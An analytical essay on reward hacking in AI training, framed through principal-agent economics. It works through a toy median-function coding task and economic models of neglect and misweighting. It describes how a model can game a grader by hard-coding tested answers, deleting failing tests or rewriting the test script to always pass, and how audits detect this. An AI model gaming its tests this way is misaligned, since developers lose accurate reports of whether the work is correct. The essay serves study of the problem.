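# Distortion and manipulation of the performance measure in reward hacking

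## Performance measures, true value and reward hacking

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a trained system gets a high score from its grader in a way that does not serve the purpose of the task. The grader can be a set of tests, a program, another model or a person. The problem is older than AI. A salesman paid by the number of contracts he signs may sign customers who never pay. Economists study such arrangements as relations between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. Around 1990 they began to model what happens when the agent's reward depends on a number that only partly tracks what the principal wants.

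An agent in that position can fail the principal in two ways. He can skip valuable work that the performance measure leaves out, or he can raise the measure through actions that are worth nothing to anyone. In both cases, the principal gets less value than the good score indicates. It is still unclear which failure better describes what trained AI systems do when they hack their reward, and the answer has practical importance for the people who train them.

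### A coding task

Suppose a function called `median` should return the middle value of a list of numbers. It works on lists of odd length, but on lists of even length it returns the larger of the two middle values instead of their average. A developer gives a language model the function and a file of five tests, and rewards the model if all five pass. Three of the tests use lists of odd length and already pass. The other two fail. One checks that the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 is 2.5, and the other checks that the median of 10, 20 is 15.

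The model can write a general repair, which sorts the list and averages the two middle values whenever the length is even. It can also make the code easy to maintain, with clear names and a comment on the even case, though no test checks for that. It can instead hard-code the answers (also called special-casing), adding one line that returns 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2 and another that returns 15 for 10, 20. The bug then remains for every other list of even length. Or it can interfere with the tests. For example, it might change the expected answers to 3 and 20, which the broken function already returns, delete the two failing tests, or rewrite the test script so that it always reports a pass.

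Researchers build real experiments similar to this toy example. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, the agent works in a directory containing the problem statement, a solution template, some test cases, and a script that runs the solution on them. The agent may view, edit and run any of these four files. *EvilGenie* holds back a random 30 per cent of the original test cases, up to ten, and does not tell the agent that they exist.

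### True value and the performance measure

In economists' terms, the developer is the principal, the model is the agent, and anything the agent can do is an action. True value, V, is what the developer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, the developer wants a `median` function that works on every list and that future programmers can read. The performance measure, P, determines the reward. In this task, P is 1 if all five tests pass and 0 otherwise.

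Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004), in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, a study of bonuses for managers at car dealerships, write the pair like this:

V = f·a + ε

P = g·a + φ

Here a is a list of how much the agent does of each action, f lists what a unit of each action adds to true value, and g lists what a unit of each adds to the measure. The dot means that one multiplies each action by its entry and adds up the results. The terms ε and φ stand for luck and for error in the measurement. For the `median` task, f and g have four entries each:

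| Action | Adds to V (f) | Adds to P (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a general repair | yes | yes |
| Make the code easy to maintain | yes | no |
| Hard-code the tested answers | next to nothing | yes |
| Interfere with the tests | nothing | yes |

The fit is rough, because five tests with one verdict do not add up smoothly, and a model that has hard-coded both answers gains nothing more by editing the test file. The two columns are still a useful way to see the problem. Economists use "distortion" for a lack of proportion between f and g, and "congruence" for the degree to which they agree. The second row puts f and g out of proportion, and the last two rows do so for quite different reasons. The best-known index of a bad measure is essentially the angle between f and g, a single number that does not show which rows caused the distortion.

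### How the reward reaches the model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This changes the model's behavior without the model deciding how to respond to the rewards, as an employee might after studying a bonus scheme. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a common version, which compares each attempt with the others at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

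Suppose the model tries the `median` repair eight times and two attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. Now suppose that one of the two passing attempts was a general repair and the other was hard-coded. Both count for +1.7. Nothing in the arithmetic separates them, because the tests did not. And if none of the eight attempts touched the test file, this round of training does nothing directly to encourage editing it, however well the trick would have paid. The reward works on behaviour that the model already produces at least now and then. (A capable model may also reason about its grader in the middle of an attempt, and then the trick does not have to turn up by blind chance.)

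The tests for `median` are unit tests, which are short programs that run one piece of code on a chosen input and compare the output with the right answer. Unit tests are one kind of grader. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human ones, and notes that one task can have more than one. Its sample coding task pairs a set of tests with a rubric that a language model uses to judge the quality of the code. If a second grader like that were added, maintainable code would start to count toward P.

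Much of what people ask of a chatbot can't be checked by running a test, so developers use a learned reward model instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score these with the reward model, and train the language model on the scores by reinforcement learning. P is now a prediction of what people would prefer, and Lambert calls this signal "at best a proxy objective". If raters liked confident answers, the reward model may give confidence high scores, and the table above would need a row for sounding confident.

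### Neglect or manipulation

Both failures can happen to the same measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the paper behind the economic theory of neglect, begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and good writing for the basic skills on standardized exams. This is neglect, in which the agent does too little of some valuable work because it has no weight in the measure. A footnote mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students the answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating. This was manipulation, since it raised the measure without adding value. Drilling students for an exam at least teaches them the skills it tests, but the Greenville scores were not evidence that the students had learned even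 those.

Gibbs and colleagues attribute both distortion and manipulation to rewarding people for an imperfect measure instead of their actual performance. This shared cause is probably why the term "reward hacking" has come to cover both in AI. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to behavior ranging from wordy answers to rewritten tests. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) follows the economists in its main model, in which the agent invests too little in the qualities that its evaluation does not cover.

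Writers who are not concerned with economics make the same choice implicitly. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that rewards from automatic checkers usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, which is a concern about neglect. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards, including unit tests, as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy" (the model in training), which rules out manipulation by assumption. The assumption might be fair if the tests run on a machine the model cannot reach, although a model that knows or guesses the inputs could still hard-code the outputs. In a directory like the one in *EvilGenie*, where the agent can open and change the test file, the assumption is false.

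The two descriptions imply different evidence. If the problem is neglect, the repaired `median` works even on untested lists, and the score is accurate about what the tests measure. The damage is that the code is tangled and hard for the next programmer to work with, which the tests don't measure. If the problem is manipulation, the score is wrong about what it is supposed to measure. When the list 4, 1, 3, 2 is changed to 4, 1, 3, 6, the hard-coded function returns 4 instead of the correct 3.5. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, relies on this kind of probe. The auditor searches the code for values that also occur in the tests, then slightly alters a suspicious input and checks the output. Interference instead leaves a change to the test file, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists altered tests and code that fits only the visible tests as separate behaviours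 with separate signs.

Neither trace is conclusive alone. A function can fail on a new list because the model made an honest mistake. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a language model to inspect code for hacks and instructs it not to flag an ordinary implementation, even one that is wrong or incomplete. Conversely, in some runs in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), the model edited the test files but also produced a correct answer, so an auditor would find a hack in the files but nothing wrong with the answer.

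The remedies also differ. The developer can address neglect by widening the measure, for instance with a rubric for readable code. More tests of whether `median` returns the right number would not improve readability. More tests do help against hard-coding, provided the model cannot see them. They are close to useless against interference, because a model that can overwrite the existing tests can overwrite the new ones too, so the developer has to prevent the model from editing the test file. A wrong diagnosis can add to the problem, because a rubric for readable code is another score that a model might inflate, for instance with decorative comments.

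Wang and Huang make a related argument that, as long as the evaluation stays fixed, the principal gains by covering more of what matters. Once an agent is capable enough to degrade the evaluation, wider coverage may be self-defeating, because the agent can degrade the evaluation faster than the principal improves it. They present this part of their paper as conjecture, and they have in mind output that is hard to assess rather than edited test files. The practical point still applies to test files, because the agent can undo the developer's extra work there too.

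### Effort as a cost

One obstacle to applying any of this economics to AI is that the models treat effort as a cost that a person bears. In Harris and Raviv (1979), the incentive problem arises because the agent "would prefer to work less, other things equal". Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent chooses a list of efforts, t, at a personal cost C(t). In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the agent's utility is the utility of his wage minus a disutility that rises more and more steeply with effort.

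A trained model has no such aversion to effort, because its training procedure contains a reward and no term for how tiring a task is. Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point, but they do this to keep training under control, and the penalty has nothing to do with whether sorting a list is more tiring than returning 2.5. Training also has no term for the dislike of risky pay that many of the economic models add. At least one of the central economic models does not need that assumption. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) allows for an agent who does not mind risk, and the problem there comes from the gap between the measure and the principal's objective.

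So each economic model needs to be checked for the role that the cost of effort plays in it. In some models, the cost only explains why the agent needs an incentive. Little is lost by dropping it from these, because reinforcement learning needs a reward signal anyway to have something to reinforce. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of the teachers, the cost also explains why a bonus for exam drill draws effort away from creative writing. The cost depends on the total attention a teacher gives to all tasks, so an hour spent on drill makes an hour spent on creative writing more costly.

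Wang and Huang try to keep that mechanism by replacing the personal cost with a finite budget of computation, which the agent must divide among the various qualities of its work. This is reasonable where the budget is tight, but it hardly is for the `median` task, where clear names and a correct average fit into the same few lines. If a model that can supply both still writes tangled code, it is more likely because no reward ever favoured clear code. That is still neglect, but competing demands did not cause it.

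A person tempted to manipulate a performance measure weighs the effort of doing so against the effort of honest work. For a model in training, the closest equivalent to effort is how rarely each kind of attempt occurs and passes. On an easy repair like `median`, honest attempts pass often and collect much of the reward. If a problem is so hard that no honest attempt passes, the only successful attempts that training can reinforce are those that hard-code answers or edit the tests.

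## Neglect of work that is not measured

Most employees earn a fixed wage, even in jobs where the employer could measure output well and a bonus would make people work harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom built their model partly to explain this. In earlier models the agent had a single task, so a bonus could only change how hard he worked. In theirs he has several tasks, so a bonus also changes how he divides his attention among them. In their main examples the agent does only honest work, yet a bonus can still leave the principal worse off than no bonus would.

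### The agent's choice among tasks

Take a teacher who spends t₁ hours a week on basic skills and t₂ hours on creative writing. The school gets a value V(t₁, t₂) from her work. She bears a cost C(t₁, t₂), which covers fatigue and whatever else she would rather be doing. The school can't observe her hours. It has only a test of basic skills, so the performance measure is

P = t₁ + ε

where ε is random error with variance σ². Creative writing does not enter P at all. The school pays her α₁P + β, in which α₁ is the bonus per point and β is a fixed salary.

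Because of the error, part of the teacher's pay depends on luck, and she dislikes that. In the model, this lowers the worth of her pay by ½ρσ²α₁², where ρ is her aversion to risk. She chooses her hours to maximize her expected wage minus C. Knowing this, the school looks for the bonus that gives the two of them the largest joint gain:

V − C − ½ρσ²α₁²

The wage does not appear here because every dollar the school pays is a dollar the teacher receives. The salary β only determines how they share the total.

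In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the text of his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) gives a better reason than simpler algebra for using a wage that rises linearly with the measure. A salesperson who earns a lump sum for reaching a monthly target may push sales into the next month once she has reached the target or has no hope of reaching it. With a constant commission rate, the next sale is worth the same to her regardless of her sales so far.

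### The best bonus when one task is unmeasured

If the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus on the test score is

α₁ = (V₁ − V₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

V₁ and V₂ are the value to the school of one more hour of each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost to the teacher of another hour of each task rises as she does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much an extra hour on one task raises the cost of a further hour on the other. The tasks are substitutes if C₁₂ is positive, as it would be if both drew on the same limited energy, and complements if it is negative, as it might be if marking essays made it easier to prepare grammar drills.

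The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of hours of creative writing that the teacher cuts when she adds an hour of basic skills. Nobody pays her extra for creative writing, so she teaches it only until she would rather stop. (This assumes that she likes teaching enough to do some of it unpaid.) An extra hour of basic skills makes her more tired, so she reaches that point sooner. The numerator of the formula is therefore the value of an extra hour of basic skills minus the value of the writing that it displaces.

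The denominator reduces the bonus to account for risk. The expression C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ measures how steeply the cost of teaching basic skills rises once the teacher has readjusted her effort on writing. The steeper the rise, the less she responds to a bonus, and the less the school gets in return for making her pay uncertain. If the test has no error, or if the agent is risk-neutral, as a model in training is, the denominator equals 1 and only the numerator remains.

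Suppose, for example, that the teacher would give 20 hours to each task on a fixed salary. An hour of basic skills is worth $10 to the school, an hour of writing is worth $8, and each extra hour of basic skills displaces half an hour of writing. Ignoring risk, the best bonus is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = $6 per hour of basic skills. Let the teacher's cost be ½(x² + y² + xy), where x and y are her departures from 20 hours on each task. With this bonus, she spends 28 hours on basic skills and 16 on writing. The school gains $48 in value and the teacher bears $24 in extra cost, so together they gain $24.

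A school that ignored writing when it set the bonus would offer the full $10. The teacher would spend about 33 hours on basic skills and 13 on writing, and the joint gain would fall to about $13. If instead each hour of basic skills led to an extra half hour of writing, the best bonus would be $14, more than the measured work alone is worth. Risk would lower these bonuses. If error in the test raised the formula's denominator to 1.5, the $6 bonus would fall to $4.

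If an hour of writing were worth more than $20, the formula's numerator would be negative, and the school would want to pay the teacher for lower scores. She could lower the scores without any effort, so paying her to do so would achieve nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that in cases like this, the best bonus can be zero even when the test is perfectly accurate.

At a bonus of $6, the teacher's students know more grammar and arithmetic than before because they have had 28 hours of teaching in those skills instead of 20. The higher score accurately reflects this gain, but it doesn't reflect the four hours of writing they lost. An auditor who checked the test papers for cheating, or gave the students a new test of the same skills, would find nothing wrong.

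### When a fixed wage is best

In the extreme case, the tasks are perfect substitutes for the agent, who cares only about his total hours and not about how he divides them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people don't mind working up to some limit. Suppose an agent is content to work 40 hours a week at fixed pay, and the principal wants him to divide that time equally between two tasks. Since he is indifferent between them, he will give 20 hours to each.

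Now the principal adds a bonus for the first task only. Since the two tasks are equally tiring, the agent moves all his time to the first, however small the bonus. If he requires a dollar more for each hour beyond 40 than for the hour before, a bonus of $5 an hour gets the principal 45 hours of the first task and none of the second. If the value of the work is √(t₁t₂), which requires time on both tasks, it falls from 20 units at fixed pay to zero. The agent actually does all of the measured work, which more than doubles from 20 hours to 45.

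Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to her without them. Any bonus for punctuality makes him neglect them entirely. Penalizing punctuality is no better, because he then stops trying to finish on time and does less work in total. A fixed price is best even if the contractor does not mind risk.

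Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that home remodeling contracts seldom reward timely completion because the reward would lead contractors to neglect quality, which is harder to measure. Delays are common, and the clause would be easy to write. Such rewards are often used in commercial construction, where buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality. This contrast fits their model, but they also mention another plausible explanation: homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would void the clause.

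The collapse to zero requires the tasks to be perfect substitutes. In the teacher example above, where the tasks compete only partly, a bonus of a few cents would take a few minutes away from writing. The size of the effect is much more sensitive to such assumptions than its direction is.

### Weaker rewards as a remedy

A principal who wants more of an unmeasured task can reward it directly, if she can find some measure for it, or she can reward the competing task less, an approach economists call low-powered incentives. Holmstrom explains that when effort on quantity and effort on quality are perfect substitutes for the agent, the bonuses for the two must be equal, or the agent will abandon the task that pays less. If the measure of quality is noisy, both bonuses must also be weak, because a strong bonus on a noisy measure exposes the agent to a lot of risk.

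The theory plausibly explains some otherwise odd pay arrangements. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, fast-food chains such as McDonald's owned about 30 per cent of their stores and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned store typically had no bonus on sales or profit. In the model, the franchisee looks after the store's long-term value because he owns it, so a strong incentive to sell today does little harm. But a sales bonus would draw the salaried manager away from upkeep, which is hard to measure.

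Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on the electronics industry. It found that the difficulty of measuring each salesperson's results best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives on commission. The model implies this result, but the research came several years earlier, so the model did not predict it in advance.

A third remedy is to split the job between agents. Holmstrom suggests that one agent could do the routine work with a strong bonus and another the innovative work with a weak one, and he mentions a similar proposal for teachers. This works only if the tasks can be done separately, unlike correctness and readability in the `median` function.

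Weakening a reward is not straightforward in reinforcement learning. If training compares each attempt with its group and divides by the group's standard deviation, halving all the rewards has no effect. The developer would instead have to train for fewer steps or strengthen the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to skip training on the tests and rely on the habits the model learned from human code. The model may still write clear names and useful comments, just as the teacher did 20 hours of creative writing without a bonus, but its code would lack whatever correctness the training would have added.

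### A budget in place of effort

Wang and Huang's agent has a computing budget instead of a cost of effort, and divides it among N qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each. They begin with five axioms. The first four are that quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only K of the N, training makes the agent respond to the evaluation, and the budget is finite. The fifth, which matters only for agents with tools, is that tools interact and their interactions create more qualities that need attention.

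The principal gives quality i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a weight rᵢ. The agent's objective mixes the two, with a share λ from the evaluation and 1 − λ from the principal's preferences, to the extent that the agent has absorbed them. A measured quality therefore has an effective weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, while an unmeasured quality has only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

Wang and Huang's distortion index, Dᵢ, is the effective weight on a quality divided by the principal's weight, wᵢ. For an unmeasured quality, it is always 1 − λ. They propose computing the index before deployment by estimating the principal's weights from experts or users and taking the evaluation's weights from the reward model.

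Their Proposition 1 states that if the evaluation omits any qualities and λ is above zero, the agent under-invests in the omitted qualities. The result holds whatever training method the developer uses. The reason is easy to see when the evaluation gives positive weight to everything it covers. Each measured quality then has a higher index than the unmeasured ones, so part of the budget moves from the unmeasured qualities to the measured ones.

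Suppose the principal values two qualities equally, but the evaluation covers only the first. Each quality equals the square root of the budget spent on it, the total budget is 1, λ = 0.5 and r = w = 1.

| Quality | Effective weight | D | Best share of budget | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Unmeasured | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

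With square roots, the agent's shares are proportional to the squares of the effective weights, so they are four to one. True value falls from √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.414 to √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.342, a loss of about 5 per cent. The measured quality rises from 0.707 to 0.894, so the agent's higher score, like the teacher's, reflects a real improvement in that quality.

The loss depends heavily on λ. At λ = 1, the agent optimizes only the evaluation, so it puts nothing into the unmeasured quality and value falls to 1. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), proves a more general version of this extreme case. If a machine optimizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes people care about, and the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Resources are limited, so the machine could raise the proxy by moving anything it still spends on an omitted attribute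 to an included one.

A larger budget would not restore the balance. Doubling it in the example doubles spending on each quality and leaves the split at 80 to 20. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, reach a similar result in a model where each copy of a language model has a fixed allowance of computation. A bigger allowance scales up the output but does not let the designer obtain any new proportions among its qualities.

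Wang and Huang acknowledge that work on a measured quality may also improve an unmeasured one, for instance when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. This corresponds to a pair of complementary tasks in the economic model. Wang and Huang expect some under-investment in the unmeasured quality to remain unless the connection between the two qualities is perfect.

### Over-supply without over-weighting

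Corollary 1(b) in Wang and Huang's paper links over-investment in a measured quality to r exceeding w, or equivalently to D exceeding 1. The example above contradicts this. The evaluation and the principal give the measured quality the same weight, so D is 1, but the agent still puts 0.8 of its budget into that quality when the best share is 0.5.

The value of r could be well below w. With r = 0.5, the effective weights are 0.75 and 0.5, and the measured quality still gets about 69 per cent of the budget. This is unavoidable with a fixed budget, because whatever the agent withholds from one quality has to go to another.

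The corollary would hold if the agent could leave effort unspent, since each quality would then depend only on its own weight. With a fixed budget, qualities have to be compared with each other, as Wang and Huang do when they discuss flattery and compare r/w for user satisfaction with r/w for accuracy. Their advice to rank qualities by D still holds, since the measured quality does have the higher index here. The error is treating 1 as the dividing line. A developer who checked that no quality had an index above 1 might conclude that nothing was over-supplied, even though the evaluation was shifting most of the budget to the qualities it covered.

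Corollary 2 has a similar problem. It describes wider coverage and better absorption of the principal's preferences as complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. In the example they are substitutes, so a developer who has made good progress on one gains less from the other. Adding the second quality to the evaluation, with its proper weight, recovers 0.414 units of value when λ is 1 but only about 0.07 when λ is 0.5, because an agent that already shares the principal's preferences has less need of a complete evaluation.

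### More tools, more to measure

Proposition 2 applies the argument to agents that use tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter. Each tool adds a quality that needs attention, and a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add one each, because tools can interact badly. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero.

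Suppose each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality that matters, and the developer can check three qualities per tool. An agent with five tools has 15 qualities, and the developer can check them all. With twenty tools it has 210, and the developer can check 60, or 29 per cent. With a hundred tools, the developer can check about 6 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but it treats all qualities as equally important. If most pairs of tools rarely interact, an evaluation could omit thousands of pairs and lose very little value. Wang and Huang concede that the number of qualities depends on how the analyst divides quality up, but reply that their results require only that K be smaller than N. That is a fair defence of Proposition 1 but a weaker one of Proposition 2, which is about the ratio K/N and so depends on how qualities are counted.

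They also consider the objection that one reward model could judge an agent's whole performance at once. They reply that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, so K is 1 however sophisticated the reward model is. This seems mistaken, because a single score that added up all the qualities with the principal's own weights would have r equal to w throughout and cause no distortion in their model. Distortion depends on which qualities affect the score and in what proportions, which is the subject of Baker's work on congruence.

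Wang and Huang predict from Proposition 2 that the same base model should do worse on unmeasured qualities when it has more tools, but they leave testing this to future work. Nadaf (2026) includes a distortion index based on theirs in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of reward models, but none of the reported experiments tests whether the index predicts a trained model's behavior. Nadaf's index is high when an evaluation fails to cover a quality, whereas Wang and Huang's is low.

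### What the proof makes inevitable

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that developers can correct, but they prove only that any incomplete evaluation leads to neglect. In the model their proof covers, every use of the budget produces some real quality, and the agent fails only by producing the qualities in the wrong proportions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, cites their work to explain how omitted qualities can stay under-developed without a malicious agent. It lists under-investment separately from the exploitation of tests and the manipulation of the environment in which code runs, and advises against pooling them into a single rate.

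The index D is undefined for manipulation. Deleting a failing test raises the score but is worth nothing to the principal, so r is positive, w is zero, and computing D would require dividing by zero. Even Wang and Huang's example of padded answers fits the formula only if the principal values length a little. They say that length has an index above 1 when the principal prefers conciseness, but if the extra words are worthless, the index is undefined. They discuss agents that degrade their own evaluation only in their conjectures. The proof therefore gives a developer good reason to expect tangled code from a model rewarded only for passing tests, but no particular reason to expect the model to edit the test file.

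## Baker's models of distorted performance measures

A performance measure can count all of an agent's work and still give him poor incentives. In Baker's 1992 model, the agent has a single task and does not mind risk, and all his work adds to both true value and the measure. The model therefore excludes competition between tasks and aversion to uncertain pay, the two things that weakened the teacher's bonus. A bonus still fails to get the best work out of him, because the measure responds more strongly to effort at some times than at others, and the times when it responds most need not be those when effort is most valuable.

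### One task in changing conditions

The principal offers a wage of S + bP, where S is a fixed salary, P is the performance measure, and b is the piece rate, or the pay per point of the measure. After accepting, the agent learns the state of the world, which determines how productive his effort will be, and then chooses his effort, e. The principal never learns the state. In any one state, another unit of effort adds Vₑ to true value and Pₑ to the measure. The algebra is simplest if Vₑ and Pₑ don't depend on e and effort costs the agent ½e².

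Another unit of effort earns the agent bPₑ and costs him e, so he stops at e = bPₑ. He and the principal would jointly gain most if he stopped at e = Vₑ. One piece rate can achieve this in every state only if Pₑ is always the same multiple of Vₑ. Otherwise the principal has to choose the rate that does best on average. With E for the average over states, the joint gain is

b·E[VₑPₑ] − ½b²·E[Pₑ²]

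and the rate that maximizes it is

b* = E[VₑPₑ] / E[Pₑ²]

The numerator is large when effort moves the measure most in the states where it also creates the most value. The denominator is large when the measure is very easy to move in some states, and this lowers the rate because a high rate would make the agent overwork there. The formula is also the slope of a least-squares regression of Vₑ on Pₑ through the origin, because the joint gain falls short of the ideal by ½E[(Vₑ − bPₑ)²] and the principal chooses b to minimize that shortfall.

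### Easy patents and hard patents

Baker applies the model to what he calls gaming, for example by a scientist who earns a fee for each patent. Suppose the scientist's effort is equally valuable every year, so that Vₑ is always 1. A unit of effort yields 1.5 patents in the half of the years when his field is easy to patent, and 0.5 in the other half. The average of VₑPₑ is then 1 and the average of Pₑ² is (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25, so the best piece rate is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

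| | Easy year | Hard year |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal effort | 1 | 1 |
| Effort at a piece rate of 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Patents from ideal effort | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Patents at a piece rate of 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The scientist puts too much effort into easy patents and far too little into hard ones. The joint gain averages 0.40 a year instead of 0.50. A rate of 1 would raise his average effort to the ideal, but he would put 1.5 units into the easy year and 0.5 into the hard one, so the average gain would fall to 0.375.

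Over one year of each kind he produces two patents, as many as he would with ideal effort, but the value of his work falls from 2 to 1.6. At the best piece rate in this model, the expected measure always equals what ideal effort would have produced. An employer who knew how many patents to expect from ideal effort would therefore see no shortfall in the count.

"Misweighting" is a more exact name for this than "gaming". It is a kind of distortion in which the measure counts real qualities of the work in the wrong proportions. Every patent is genuine, but the scientist earns the same fee for an easy year's patent, worth two thirds of a unit, as for a hard year's, worth 2. A grader that awarded one point per solved programming problem, whatever the problem was worth, could misdirect a model in a similar way.

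The loss depends on the scientist knowing what kind of year it is before he chooses his effort. If he didn't know, he would expect one patent per unit of effort, and a rate of 1 would get the ideal effort from him every year. The patent count would be just as erratic, but he couldn't take advantage of it. A model that can read its tests before writing code resembles the informed scientist. If the tests are hidden, the model can benefit from their flaws only by luck, at least until it learns to recognize the kinds of problem that tend to have weak tests.

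### Several actions and one angle

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) considers an agent with several actions and describes a performance measure by two parameters, its distortion and its risk. It uses the same equations as the study of car dealerships, V = f·a + ε and P = g·a + φ. Suppose the agent's cost is half the sum of his squared actions, and let σ² be the variance of φ. At piece rate b, he increases each action until its marginal cost equals its marginal reward, which gives a = bg. The principal would like a = f. She can scale all the actions up or down together by changing b, but their proportions are always those of g.

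Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, build on this model and write the best piece rate as

b* = FG cos θ / (G² + ρσ²)

F and G are the lengths of f and g (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), θ is the angle between them, and ρ is again the agent's aversion to risk. The cosine of θ is the dot product f·g divided by FG. It is 1 when f and g point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which makes the best bonus zero.

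If risk does not matter, the principal's best choice is the point on the line through g nearest to f. There she can achieve cos²θ of the ideal gain, where θ is the angle between f and g. This share is 75 per cent at 30 degrees, 50 per cent at 45 degrees and 25 per cent at 60 degrees. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives the squared form and credits Baker with the cosine.

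Suppose a developer values correctness at 3 per unit and readability at 4, while the grader gives them weights of 4 and 3. Both weight vectors have length 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. The best rate is also 0.96. At that rate, the agent supplies 3.84 units of correctness and 2.88 of readability, whereas the developer wanted 3 and 4. The joint gain is 11.52 instead of 12.5, or 92 per cent. The patents example fits the same formula if one treats effort in an easy year and effort in a hard year as two actions. Then f is (1, 1), g is (1.5, 0.5) and cos²θ is 0.8, which matches the drop from 0.50 to 0.40.

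Budde shows that the joint gain equals the ideal gain multiplied by two separate factors, cos²θ for the angle and 1/(1 + ρσ²/G²) for risk. For a risk-neutral agent (ρ = 0), the risk factor is 1 and only the angle reduces the gain.

### When the angle is a poor guide

The index assumes that all actions are equally costly and that doing one does not affect the cost of another. In Budde's counterexample, the principal values only the first of two actions but the measure counts both equally, so the angle between f and g is 45 degrees and the index is one half. However, the two actions are complements, so doing one lowers the cost of the other. The ideal plan therefore includes some of the second action, and the principal can get three quarters of the ideal gain. If the actions were instead independent but the second cost nine times as much as the first, the angle would still be 45 degrees, but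 the agent would do little of the second action and the principal could get 90 per cent of the ideal gain.

Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, proves that among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, a perfectly congruent one is guaranteed to be the best only if all tasks are equally difficult and do not affect one another. This result depends on the agent being risk-averse. If the agent is risk-neutral, a perfectly congruent measure still leads to the ideal actions, however much effort they take.

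Unequal costs are therefore not a problem for a developer with a fully congruent grader. But such a grader may not exist, and with any other grader, unequal costs make the cosine an unreliable estimate of the damage. In training, a behaviour's rarity plays the role of its cost, and some behaviours are far rarer than others. A large flaw could give a grader a very low cosine but do little harm, as long as the model almost never encountered it.

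### Correlation before and after the reward

A measure that has tracked true value in the past may stop tracking it once people reward it, and the vector model explains why. V and P both depend on the agent's actions and on luck, represented by ε and φ. While nobody rewards P, the agent's actions may hardly vary, in which case the correlation between V and P comes mostly from ε and φ. Rewarding P changes the actions, and the resulting changes in V and P depend on f and g.

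Suppose V = a₁ + z and P = a₂ + z, where z is shared luck, such as an economic boom that raises both a firm's value and its quarterly sales. While the actions stay fixed, V and P are perfectly correlated. Once the principal rewards P, the agent raises a₂, which does not affect V because f and g are at right angles. Now suppose V = a₁ + ε and P = a₁ + φ, where the errors are large and unrelated. With a₁ fixed, the correlation is zero, but a risk-neutral agent rewarded on P will do exactly what the principal wants.

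The same thing could happen with tests of code. Across a thousand programming problems, passing the tests may correlate almost perfectly with being correct, because a model gets the easy problems right and fails the hard ones. The developer can infer very little from that correlation about how hard-coding would affect test results or correctness.

Baker used the idea to explain why measures that seem informative degrade. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's summary, a school system may give standardized tests but keep the scores out of teachers' pay, because paying for scores would lead teachers to teach to the test. They add that the incentive remains even without a bonus for scores, because a head teacher who takes high scores as a sign of talent may later give that teacher a raise or a better class. A benchmark that no one trains on could create similar pressure if developers used it to choose which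 version of a model to keep.

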